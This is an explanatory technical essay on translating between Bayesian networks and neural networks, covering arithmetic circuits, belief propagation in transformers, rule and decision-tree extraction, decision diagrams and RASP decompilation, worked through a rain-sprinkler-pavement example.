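Translating a Bayesian network into a neural network is easier than the reverse, because the translator already knows what every number means. A program can follow a fixed procedure to copy its probability tables into a network of simple units, without training. Training helps when the tables are incomplete or wrong, or when exact answers would take too long to compute, but it can make the original model harder to recognise.

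### From a query to an arithmetic circuit

An arithmetic circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the answer to a query. For the pavement, it has six inputs that work as switches, one for each value of each variable: r and r′ for rain and no rain, s and s′ for the sprinkler on and off, w and w′ for a wet and a dry pavement. A switch is 0 if the observations rule out its value, and 1 otherwise. The circuit computes two subtotals and combines them:

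A = 0.3 s (0.99 w + 0.01 w′) + 0.7 s′ (0.90 w + 0.10 w′)

B = 0.3 s (0.80 w + 0.20 w′) + 0.7 s′ (0.05 w + 0.95 w′)

output = 0.2 r A + 0.8 r′ B

The same circuit handles all 27 queries. Finding the probability of rain given a wet pavement, for example, takes two runs. In the first, w′ is 0 and the other switches are 1, so A is 0.927, B is 0.275 and the output is 0.4054, the probability of a wet pavement. In the second, r′ is also 0 and the output is 0.1854, the probability of both rain and a wet pavement. Dividing the second output by the first gives 0.457. If the sprinkler is also known to be on, s′ is 0 in both runs and the answer is 0.236.

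*On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks* (Choi, Wang and Darwiche, 2018) explains that the classical inference algorithms build and evaluate such a circuit on the fly, while other programs compile it once and keep it. A stored circuit looks a lot like a neural network, with fixed wiring, adjustable numbers and a single pass from input to output. The main difference is that its units can multiply activations, whereas an ordinary neural network unit adds up weighted inputs. The circuit's adjustable numbers are all table entries, and its intermediate values have meanings too. For instance, A is the probability of the observations about the sprinkler and the pavement if it is raining. To account for the better drains, a person changes only the 0.90 and the 0.10 beside it.

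Gradient descent can also train circuits, by adjusting the table entries until the answers to one query fit a set of labelled examples. Choi and colleagues point out that such training does not change the independence assumptions, because they are part of the circuit's wiring. They add that a designer can hold known entries constant during training, especially the zeros and ones that express logical constraints.

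There is more reason to doubt the trained entries. Suppose the examples cover only one query, the probability of rain given the state of the pavement and the sprinkler. The second town's different tables give the same answers to that query, so training could just as well produce those. The number labelled "wet, given rain alone" would then not be the frequency its label describes.

### Why a neural network can express more

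In practice, neural networks have outperformed circuits that can learn from examples and also include background knowledge, even though neural networks start with no such knowledge. Choi and colleagues think part of the reason is that the functions a Bayesian network query can compute are too restricted.

The restriction shows up with soft evidence, meaning an observation that favours one value without settling the matter. Say a camera sees the pavement at dusk, and its picture favours wet over dry in the ratio λ to 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the pavement is certainly wet, and at λ = 0.5 the picture is uninformative. Setting w = λ and w′ = 1 − λ in the circuit gives

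P(rain | picture) = (0.0146 + 0.1708 λ) / (0.5946 − 0.1892 λ)

which rises from 0.025 at λ = 0 through 0.2 at λ = 0.5 to 0.457 at λ = 1. With one piece of soft evidence, every query on every Bayesian network has this form, one straight line divided by another. Such a fraction can rise or fall over the whole range, but it can't rise and then fall. With more pieces of evidence, the top and the bottom are each multilinear, which means that they may contain products such as λ₁λ₂ but never a square such as λ₁². Neural networks with sigmoid or ReLU units are universal approximators. Given enough units, they can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on such inputs.

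This gap exists only when the inputs are graded. With yes-or-no inputs, a table with one row per combination can represent any function of them. *The Computational Power of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Brulé, 2016) accordingly classes both full Bayesian networks and multilayer neural networks as universal approximators. But a table for a thousand black-or-white pixels would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

Brulé also shows that a Bayesian network can be expressive without being readable. He proves that a Bayesian network repeated over time can carry out any computation if it can include continuous variables. His construction stores a program's whole memory in the digits of two such variables. The graph is small and clearly labelled, but nobody could follow the computation by reading it. Brulé admits that the construction rather abuses the idea of a probabilistic model, since nothing in it is uncertain.

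### Tables that depend on the evidence

A ReLU consists of two straight lines and a test that picks between them. Choi and colleagues therefore added tests to Bayesian networks. In their "testing Bayesian networks", some nodes have, for each setting of their parents, two sets of probabilities and a threshold. The program computes the probability of that setting given the evidence on the node's ancestors. It uses one set if the result reaches the threshold and the other if it doesn't.

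For example, suppose a caretaker puts mats on the pavement whenever the probability that it is wet reaches 0.6. The probability of slipping on a wet pavement is 0.30 without mats and 0.05 with them. On a dry pavement it is 0.02 with or without mats. Before anyone looks outside, the pavement is wet with probability 0.405, so there are no mats and the probability of a slip is 0.134. Learning that the sprinkler is on raises the probability of a wet pavement to 0.838, so the caretaker puts out the mats and the probability of a slip drops to 0.045. As the probability of a wet pavement increases, the risk of a slip rises, drops at 0.6 and then rises again, a pattern that no single table could produce.

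The extra power makes the network's probabilities harder to interpret. With the sprinkler off, the probability of a slip is 0.082. Averaging the two cases, 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.7 × 0.082, gives 0.071, but the network gives 0.134 when nothing is observed. In an ordinary Bayesian network these two figures always agree, because every probability comes from one joint distribution. A testing network is a collection of Bayesian networks that share a graph, and the evidence determines which one is used. A reader can still inspect each table, but has to know what evidence the observer had to tell which one applies.

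The proof that testing networks are universal approximators is easiest to see for a rising function f of a single input x. The network has N testing nodes, whose thresholds make more of them switch on as x grows. A final node copies one of them at random, so its probability of being "yes" is the share that are on. With 100 testing nodes, the designer can set the thresholds so that this share follows f in steps of 0.01. The 37th node then indicates only that f(x) has passed 0.37. Choi and colleagues also prove that a circuit with tests can reproduce any network of ReLU units at a proportional size, although some of the circuit's parameters may be negative and therefore cannot be probabilities.

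For their experiments, they compiled a testing network with two inputs and four testing nodes, and trained the circuit on five smooth functions, each sampled at 1,024 points on a 32 × 32 grid. They replaced the hard threshold with a sigmoid that blends the two tables, so that gradient descent could adjust it. The circuit approximated four of the functions well but struggled with the fifth, a steep step. An ordinary arithmetic circuit approximated only one of the five well, and on the steep step it effectively learned a flat plane. Two wavier functions needed more testing nodes, and the fit improved as the number increased from 4 to 8 to 16. These results support the theory for functions of two variables, but they don't show that such circuits can compete with neural networks on images or text, where the structure of the model matters at least as much and somebody would have to supply it.

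### The cost of exact answers

A compiled circuit runs in time proportional to its size, which can be enormous. The size depends mainly on the treewidth of the graph, roughly the number of variables the calculation must keep together at its worst point when it eliminates them in the best order. Briglia, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, report that the computation needed for variable elimination grows with d × cʷ, where d is the number of variables, c the most values any of them can take and w the treewidth. A chain of 900 yes-or-no variables has treewidth 1, so the product is 1,800. If the same 900 variables form a 30 × 30 grid, the treewidth is 30 and the product is about a trillion.

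A neural network does the same amount of computation for every input, easy or hard. Since exact inference is NP-hard in general, a neural network of moderate size very probably can't answer every query exactly on every large Bayesian network. Its designer has to accept approximate answers, restrict the kind of graph or let the neural network grow very large. In practice, the difficulty of exact inference varies. On random sparse networks of 1,000 nodes or more, Briglia and colleagues found that a standard library needed tens of seconds per exact query. Their own version took less than half a second on a graphics processor, but at 10,000 nodes it ran out of memory on two of the five networks they tried.

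### Belief propagation as adding log-odds

Belief propagation, the message-passing method that Pearl proposed in the 1980s, replaces one large calculation with many small ones, in which each node combines messages from its neighbours. For yes-or-no variables, the node combines them by addition, because independent pieces of evidence add up when probabilities are expressed as log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Alan Turing and I. J. Good also added log-odds to combine clues when they were breaking the Enigma cipher.

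The prior log-odds of rain are −1.386, and seeing a wet pavement adds 1.215, the logarithm of the factor of 3.37 from the earlier calculation. The sum is −0.171, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.457. If somebody then comes in with a wet umbrella, which is five times as probable when it's raining as when it isn't, the rain node adds ln 5 = 1.609 and the probability of rain rises to 0.808.

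The message of 1.215 depends on the sprinkler. The sprinkler node sends its probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, to the pavement's table. A program uses them as weights to average the rows of the table, which gives 0.927 with rain and 0.275 without. It then sends the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers to the rain node. Once the sprinkler is known to be on, the weights become 1 and 0, the ratio becomes 0.99 / 0.80, and the message shrinks to 0.213. Explaining away is therefore computed in the table, and the rain node only adds the messages it receives.

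Belief propagation gives exact answers once messages have crossed the whole graph, provided the graph has no loops when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Pearl's full pavement example has a loop. The season affects both rain and the sprinkler, and both affect the pavement, so evidence about the season reaches the pavement by two routes, which the algorithm treats as independent. On graphs with loops, belief propagation may never settle, and if it does, its answers are generally approximate.

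### Coppola's argument about transformers

A transformer layer has suitable parts for this algorithm, because attention can fetch values from other positions and the feedforward network can combine them. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, sets out explicit weights for the purpose. Each node of the graph becomes a token that carries its current belief, its own index and a neighbour's index. One attention head looks for the token with the matching index and copies that token's belief, and a second head does the same for another neighbour. The feedforward network then combines the two beliefs, m₀ and m₁:

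new belief = σ(logit(m₀) + logit(m₁))

where σ is the logistic function. One layer performs one round of message passing, and a step with more than two inputs can be broken into pairs, which takes more layers but no more heads. Other researchers have built compilers that turn ordinary programs into transformer weights in a similar spirit. The result is readable because somebody assigned each token to a named proposition beforehand.

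Coppola concludes that such a transformer can't hallucinate on a knowledge base without loops, where hallucinating means returning a belief other than the correct posterior. That posterior is correct only relative to the knowledge base. If the tables give the sprinkler a 0.3 probability of running when it actually runs every day, the transformer will compute wrong answers from them.

Coppola's headline theorem goes much further. It states that every transformer with sigmoid activations, whatever its weights, performs belief propagation on an "implicit factor graph". A factor graph links variables through tables of non-negative numbers. In this one, the variables are the token positions, the attention weights supply the links and the feedforward weights supply the tables. Coppola calls the proof definitional because he constructs the graph so that belief propagation on it matches the transformer's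 computation. He answers the objection that this makes the theorem trivial by arguing that the match is informative, since nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation.

The architecture doesn't match the formula very well. Coppola describes a feedforward layer that takes weighted sums of its inputs, but the formula needs the log-odds of those inputs. For example, two beliefs of 0.5 carry no information and should combine to 0.5, but adding them directly with weights of 1 and no bias gives σ(1) = 0.731.

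The formula also leaves out the table that turns a neighbour's belief into evidence. In Coppola's example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8, Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and two attention heads fetch these values for the node "Jack and Jill date". The formula adds their log-odds and gives 0.727, which treats each liking as separate evidence that they are dating. If the two only date when each likes the other, and the two likings are independent, the answer should be 0.32. A Bayesian network would specify in a table which of these assumptions applies.

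Coppola checked his proofs with Lean, a program that verifies that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms supplied to it. Lean cannot check whether those definitions describe real transformers, or belief propagation as Pearl defined it. Coppola also proves a converse, that a sigmoid transformer with exact posteriors must have particular weights and must therefore compute the same quantities internally. This proof assumes that the network combines messages by a formula of the type above. It therefore excludes other methods, and does not show in general that networks with the same behaviour perform the same computation.

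For the training experiment, Coppola generated 20,000 random factor graphs, each with two yes-or-no variables and one table of four numbers, and trained a transformer with about 5,000 weights on 18,000 of them. On the other 2,000, the transformer's answers were off by 0.00075 on average. In one case it returned 0.7338 where the exact answer was 0.7349. The accuracy is impressive, but the task is small. With only two variables, the probability of the first is the sum of two table entries divided by the sum of all four, and no message has to pass through an intermediate node. Coppola also tested belief propagation itself, without a transformer, on 500 random graphs with one or two loops and at most six variables. It converged every time, with average errors below 0.004.

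The trained network used ReLU, the software's default, so the theorems for sigmoid units do not cover it. Coppola accepts this and says that a ReLU network has found some way to the right answers that need not involve the quantities in his proof. Current language models also mostly use ReLU-like functions, so his paper offers at most an analogy for them.

Even if the theorem held for every transformer, the implicit factor graph would not be an explicit model. A transformer with random weights has such a graph too, so having one is not evidence that the model has learned anything. The graph's nodes are positions in a text, and position 12 may hold "rain" in one sentence and "the" in the next. Its links are attention weights, which change with every input, so nobody could look up how often rain wets the pavement or change the answer by editing one entry. Coppola distinguishes "grounded" networks,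 in which somebody has declared what each node stands for, from language models, which in his view have no declared concepts. By his own account, then, the hard part of translation is still to be done.

Other analyses of ordinary attention do not assume sigmoid units, but they depend on other conditions. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) relates attention to max-product belief propagation, a variant in which each node keeps track of its most probable value. The paper approximates the logarithm of each message with a quadratic curve around its peak. The best value for a node is then an average of the values at which its neighbours' messages peak, weighted by the sharpness of each peak, and attention computes a weighted average of this sort. The correspondence is only as accurate as the quadratic approximation. Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes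 Processes*, gives a formal proof that transformers perform exact Bayesian inference if their internal updates satisfy a certain Bayesian condition. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given trained model meets that condition.

### Rules as a starting point for training

A designer can also set the initial weights by hand and then adjust them by training. The best-known early system of this kind is KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, which Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and colleagues developed around 1990. It started from rules rather than from a Bayesian network. Each rule became a unit, and each of its conditions became a connection with a large weight, positive if the condition had to hold and negative if it had to be false. The bias was set so that the unit turned on only when all the conditions were met. The designers then added weak connections to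 the other inputs, so that training could add conditions the rules had missed, and trained the network with back-propagation.

The rule "if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is off, suspect rain" could become a unit with a weight of 4 on a wet pavement, −4 on the sprinkler and a bias of −2. Before any training, it does fairly well:

| Pavement | Sprinkler | Output of the rule's unit | Correct probability of rain |
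|---|---|---|---|
| wet | off | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| wet | on | 0.119 | 0.236 |
| dry | off | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| dry | on | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Training would bring the two columns closer, and it would take fewer examples than if the network had started from random weights. Before training, a person can read the rule off the weights. After training, the unit still has the rule's name but may no longer compute the rule. If training pushed the weight on the sprinkler towards zero and another unit compensated, the label would be wrong and no error message would appear.

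*Neural Propagation of Beliefs* uses a Bayesian network to organise the variables and encodes the probability distributions over them in the firing rates of groups of model neurons. *Neural Networks Processing Mean Values of Random Variables* reports that the average values decoded from a network built this way closely matched those calculated directly. Each variable corresponds to a population of neurons, so a reader needs both the graph and the decoding rule to interpret the network.

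### Networks that learn Bayesian answers from examples

A designer can also leave the weights entirely to training and use the Bayesian network only to guide that training. In *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy*, Rabaey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on samples from one small Bayesian network to estimate conditional probabilities, and tried two ways of training it to respect known independences. Its estimates were approximate, about as accurate as those of a Bayesian network fitted to the same samples, and slightly more accurate when samples were scarce. Incorrect independence relations made both kinds of model less stable.

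A neural network trained to imitate a Bayesian network could eventually accept inputs that a probability table can't, such as free text. But it only tends to follow the Bayesian network's graph. In a compiled circuit, the wiring makes rain and the sprinkler independent, whereas in the trained network somebody has to test whether they still are. A person also can no longer read the pavement's probability table directly and has to query the network for each entry.

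In later experiments, transformers came much closer to exact answers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested networks on "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial tasks in which a formula gives the correct posterior and there are too many cases to memorise. One kind of task required the network to eliminate hypotheses as evidence came in, and another required it to track a changing hidden state. Small transformers matched the exact posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while the errors of plain feedforward networks of similar capacity were orders of magnitude larger. The researchers attribute the difference partly to attention, which can retrieve a stored hypothesis by its content, wherever it is in the sequence.

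A wind tunnel rules out memorisation, but a model could still learn a shortcut that works only for the kinds of cases seen in training. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) tests for this by withholding one kind of case. The sequences came from three contexts, each with a parent variable and two children that depended on it with a different strength. In one context, training never asked the model to predict the parent after it had seen both children. A model that had learned a separate trick for each context should have failed there, but predictions were good across 45 models of 4,051 weights each. The models used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the result is closer to ordinary language models than Coppola's theorems are. However, the researchers kept the version of each model that came closest to the exact probabilities on validation data, which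 biases the result somewhat towards agreement.

These tests mostly concern behaviour, but Agarwal and colleagues also found orderly patterns in the activations that varied with the posterior's uncertainty. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* describes transformers that perform partial Bayesian updating, limited by what attention can do in parallel.

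Some transformers learn to do inference for a whole family of models instead of one. According to *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks* (2025), a transformer can estimate a Bayesian network's tables from samples in its input and then generate a new sample. Given a few hundred days of records about rain, sprinkler and pavement, it would in effect count how often the pavement was wet on days with rain and no sprinkler. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, although the paper's experiments were successful. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), a transformer trained on synthetic data produced posterior samples very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard but slower method.

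The weights of these systems hold a method of estimation, while the facts about the pavement are in the input. If the model wrote out the table it had estimated, a person could check it against the records, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

### Keeping the graph and replacing the tables

Briglia and colleagues change less in their Neural Bayesian Networks, published in October 2026. They keep the graph but allow a small neural network to replace any conditional probability table. This neural network takes the values of the node's parents and returns a probability distribution for the node. The joint distribution is still the product of these local distributions, so the independences that follow from the graph remain guaranteed. A designer can mix the two, for example by using a table for rain and a neural network for the depth of a puddle.

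A probability table grows quickly with the number of parents, and it can't handle a continuous parent such as temperature unless the values are divided into bins. The standard model for continuous variables assumes that a node's average is a weighted sum of its parents, with bell-shaped scatter of constant width around it. When the real scatter has two peaks, more data doesn't help. On networks of 50 such variables, the standard model's error on new data stayed the same as the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 rows, and a neural version trained on the smallest set already did better. In queries on similar networks, the neural version's error was between a third and 60% of the standard model's.

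Briglia and colleagues kept the tables for networks of discrete variables, such as yes-or-no variables. Their accuracy matched that of an established library, as expected, because both do the same calculation. Their gain in speed comes mainly from answering many queries at once. With 1,024 queries in a batch, one of the sampling methods took 0.09 milliseconds per query, 1/456 of the time it took for a single query. For a single continuous query, the established library was faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds compared with 12.

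Flexible parts also took much longer to train. The main neural variant exceeded a 20-minute limit at some size between 100 and 500 nodes. On a published healthcare network, its error was about six times that of a rival program, though it did best on two other networks with mixed variables. The designer still has to choose the right kind of part for each node and draw the graph, which the method assumes is correct. The method also assumes that every variable was observed in every training example.

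After training, a person can still read which variables influence which, and can replace the part for the pavement without changing the part for rain. However, the neural parts no longer contain probability tables that a person can read. This matters little when a node has two or three parents, since anyone can feed in parent values and plot the resulting distributions. But a node with fifty parents is hard to interpret for the same reason as a whole neural network, though on a smaller scale, because its behaviour depends on weights that stand for nothing in particular.

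## Replacing a trained network with rules, trees or programs that behave the same

Someone who starts with a trained network has only its weights, so the least demanding goal is to build an explicit model that returns the same outputs. Some kinds of network always have an exact replacement, but it can be far too large to write down. Smaller replacements usually match the network on only some inputs.

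### ReLU networks as decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input. Each result determines the next test, until the path ends in a leaf that holds the output. The rain network with the hidden unit h = max(0, W + S − 1) amounts to a tree with one test, whether W + S is greater than 1.

- If not, h is 0, and the log-odds of rain are −3.638 + 5.142 W − 0.744 S.
- If so, h is W + S − 1, and the log-odds are −1.705 + 3.209 W − 2.677 S.

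Once we know whether a ReLU is on or off, we can replace it with a weighted sum of the inputs. For a wet pavement (W = 1), the second formula becomes 1.504 − 2.677 S, the same formula as the single unit that worked only on wet days.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this to larger networks. The tree first tests whether each unit in the first layer is on. The results determine which weighted sum of the original inputs reaches each unit in the second layer, and therefore which tests come next. With d hidden units, the tree has at most 2ᵈ leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind.

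In a small example, Aytekin trained a network to compute y = x² from 5,000 values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. It had four hidden units, which used a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. The tree therefore had 16 leaves, but no input could reach most of them. One path, for instance, required x to be below −1.16 and also at least 0.32. Removing the impossible paths left five leaves:

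| Range of x | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

A person can find the network's faults in this table without running the network. The ranges are not symmetrical about zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. Between about −0.12 and 0.21 it returns negative numbers, although the square of a real number is never negative. Above 1 its output follows a straight line, so for x = 10 it returns 31.9 instead of 100.

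The number of impossible paths depends on the number of inputs. A first layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With one input, the units can switch at no more than 64 points, which divide the line into at most 65 pieces. With two inputs, 64 straight lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 inputs or more, every combination can occur, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs. Aytekin suggests also removing leaves that no training example reaches, but the tree then gives no output for a new input that belongs in one of them. If the network uses smooth activation functions, the exact tree would be infinite, because those functions have no straight pieces.

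A neural network avoids this growth by using the same weights on many paths. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use this to train trees in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, since M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. In the opposite direction, a neural network can reproduce any decision tree with a number of units proportional to the tree's size.

### Decision diagrams and Boolean circuits

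A binary decision diagram arranges yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and its paths can merge where the rest of the decision is the same. Merging can save a lot of space. To tell whether an odd number of 256 pixels are white, a tree needs 2²⁵⁶ leaves. A diagram needs only 511 questions, because at each pixel it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) translated networks whose inputs and activations are all 0 or 1. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold, so it computes a logical function. In their example, a unit has weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 on inputs A, B and C, and a threshold of 0.52. It needs either A or B to turn on when C is 0, and both when C is 1. A unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 follows the same rule.

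These two units have the same diagram, although their weights differ. *BDD4BNN* (2021), which uses decision diagrams to analyse networks with binary weights, cites a proof that such diagrams can serve as a canonical form, meaning that each function has only one diagram for a given order of questions. Translating into a diagram therefore removes the redundancy in the weights.

Shi and colleagues could compile a single unit with an algorithm originally written for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple Bayesian networks where one variable is the only parent of all the others. Such a classifier compares a sum of log-odds with a threshold, as a unit does with the sum of its weighted inputs. However, compiling even one unit is NP-hard, and the proven upper bound on the size of its diagram grows as 2^(n/2) for n inputs, which is more than 10³⁸ for 256 inputs.

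If the weights are whole numbers, the limit on the diagram's size is much lower. It is proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, so rounding the weights makes larger units manageable. Shi and colleagues trained single units with 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and rounded the weights before compiling the units. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

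For whole networks, Shi and colleagues connected the logical circuits of the units and compiled the result into a sentential decision diagram, which is more flexible than an ordinary decision diagram. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), which uses the same format to verify networks, notes that some functions have small sentential diagrams even though their ordinary diagrams are exponentially large. Shi and colleagues' networks took black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels and had two small convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights to each patch of the image. One network distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy, and its exact replacement had 5,900 nodes. The replacements for two others, which distinguished ones from twos, had 1,298 and 203 nodes.

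A circuit of this size lets researchers answer questions about all 2²⁵⁶ possible images without listing them. Shi and colleagues could determine which pixels never affected the network's answer, which could change it in only one direction, and the smallest set of pixels that guaranteed an answer. For one image of a zero, three white pixels guaranteed the answer, whatever the values of the other 253. When they kept those three and filled in the rest to look like a one, the network still classified the image as a zero.

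The replacements also showed that the two networks for ones and twos, despite similar accuracy (98.18% and 96.93%), differed in how easily their answers could be changed. Averaged over all possible images, changing the first network's answer requires flipping 11.77 pixels, compared with 3.62 for the second. Almost all possible images look like noise, so the averages on test images matter more in practice. These are 4.47 and 2.61, so the first network's answers are still harder to change, but by a smaller margin.

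These questions are hard to answer directly from the weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that logic solvers can search larger networks for a single counterexample. Averaging over all images, however, requires counting, which is harder. Compilation does the difficult computation once, but fails if the circuit doesn't fit in memory.

### A Petri net that keeps the steps

*From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) translates a binary network, whose inputs, weights and activations are all −1 or +1, into a Petri net that also follows the network's intermediate steps. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens sit in places, and a transition can move them only when every place that feeds it holds a token. Every product, sum and threshold in the network gets its own places and transitions, one for each value it might take, so a run of the Petri net records the calculation.

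The example network used by Chan and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are the same. The Petri net has 66 places and 60 transitions, while a table with four rows would give the same outputs. Chan and colleagues checked all four input combinations and verified that no order of steps could lead to a wrong answer. The record shows that when both inputs are −1 and the second changes to +1, the sums in both hidden units change, but only one unit's activation changes, which changes the output from −1 to +1.

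Such a translation has to match even how the network handles a sum of zero. The paper's formal definition turns that sum into −1, but its worked example turns it into +1. If the example followed the definition, the same weights would give the opposite output for all four inputs.

Chan and colleagues call their work a first step. It has no general proof that the translation is correct, and does not yet cover convolutional layers. Verifying a larger Petri net may be harder than building one, because the software has to consider all the arrangements of tokens the net can reach, and their number can grow considerably faster than the net.

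### An infinite graphical model

A probabilistic graph can also replace a neural network exactly. Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, construct an infinite tree of variables that corresponds exactly to a given neural network. Running the network once then performs exact inference in this tree, although it would only approximate inference in an ordinary graphical model.

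A small calculation suggests why infinitely many variables help. Suppose a hidden unit has activation 0.5 and feeds an output unit through a weight of 4, with no bias. The network returns σ(4 × 0.5) = 0.881, where σ is the logistic function. If the hidden unit were instead a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.5, the output would be σ(0) = 0.5 half the time and σ(4) = 0.982 the other half, averaging 0.741. If many independent copies of that variable split the weight equally, the fraction that are "yes" settles near 0.5, and the average output approaches 0.881 as the number of copies grows.

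The correspondence gives the network's calculations a probabilistic interpretation, but the tree is infinite, so no one can write it out, and its hidden variables are unnamed.

### Approximate rules and trees

Because exact replacements grow so quickly, most methods for extracting rules and trees allow some disagreement with the network. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) counts Craven and Shavlik, who published their algorithm TREPAN in 1996, among the first to approximate neural networks with trees. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle that gives an output for any input. The same survey describes a successor, DecText, designed to increase fidelity to the network while keeping the tree small.

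An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows. If it starts with 1,000 examples and splits them evenly five times, about 31 are left at each node for choosing the next question. TREPAN can generate more inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and use the network to label them. The other main difference, described in *X-TREPAN* (2015), is that TREPAN always expands the node expected to increase fidelity the most, so a person who stops it early should already have the most useful questions.

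*NN2Rules* (2022) defines fidelity as the share of test examples on which the extracted rules and the network make the same decision. The rain network can illustrate what this measures. Suppose it outputs "rain" when the probability exceeds one half, which happens only if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is off. Three possible replacements would score as follows, using the frequencies in the original probability tables:

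| Replacement | Fidelity | Fidelity if the sprinkler never runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never predict rain | 84.6% | 78.0% |
| Predict rain if the pavement is wet | 74.9% | 100% |
| Predict rain if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is off | 100% | 100% |

The longest rule has perfect fidelity, but fidelity doesn't always increase with size. A rule that ignores the evidence has higher fidelity than the rule about wet pavements until the sprinkler breaks. Perfect fidelity to the decisions also doesn't preserve the probabilities, since the third rule treats 0.236 and 0.012 alike.

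A high fidelity score can also be misleading. If a network is right 95% of the time, a set of rules that is always right has a fidelity of 95% but reproduces none of the network's mistakes. *NN2Rules* therefore also measures fidelity on just the examples that the network gets wrong, which matter most to someone debugging it.

Reported fidelity scores vary widely. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020), TREPAN scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on three tasks but only about 0.3 on a fourth. One remedy is to train the network so that a tree can imitate it. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) adds a penalty that favours simpler trees. Trees extracted from these networks scored at least 0.90 in all but one case, and the penalties tested generally improved fidelity while shortening the average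 path through the tree. The gain in readability comes partly from changing the network, so this method does not help with a network already in use.

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) uses a tree that sends each input down both branches in learned proportions. The network can label large amounts of new data for the tree to learn from. According to the paper, the tree may perform slightly worse than the network, but it is often faster and a person can follow its decisions.

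*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, an algorithm for extracting trees that are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with high probability, the tree will disagree with the network on only a small share of inputs drawn from the same source as the examples used to build it. TREPAC uses the PAC framework to set the number of examples and the size of the tree in advance. The paper applies it to classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer, to study gender bias.

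### Why small rule sets are hard to find

Finding the smallest exact set of rules is NP-hard. Units that output 0 or 1 can act as "and", "or" and "not", so a network of them can encode any logical formula. The smallest set of rules for outputting 1 is empty exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast method for finding smallest rule sets would therefore determine whether any formula can be true. That problem is NP-complete, so such a method very probably does not exist. Shi and colleagues point out that even for a single unit, it is NP-hard to decide whether an input makes any difference to the output.

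Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard too. Practical algorithms such as TREPAN therefore choose one question at a time and can miss a smaller tree.

Sometimes no small set of rules in a given format can replace a network. A unit that turns on when at least 11 of its 20 inputs are on needs 167,960 rules of the form "if these 11 inputs are on", one for each choice of 11 inputs. One rule is enough in a format that allows conditions such as "at least 11 of these 20". MofN, an early extraction method developed for KBANN-type networks, used conditions of this form. The size of a replacement therefore depends on the language as well as the network, which is a reason to look for languages that suit transformers.

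### Compiling programs into transformers and back

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. A "select" operation sets which positions each position attends to, an "aggregate" operation averages information from them, and other operations act on each position separately. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

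Tracr can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as a researcher wants, so several groups have used it to train neural networks to translate the weights back into programs. In one project, 73% of the recovered programs behaved like the originals, but the decompiler was about a thousand times as large as the networks it translated. Compiled weights also form unusually clear patterns, without superposition, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on ordinary trained weights.

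In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with transformers trained in the standard way. They first rewrite the transformer as a program in their own dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads. The method replaces layer normalisation, which rescales the activations by their spread on each input, with a fixed scale. The rewriting is exact if this simplification is valid.

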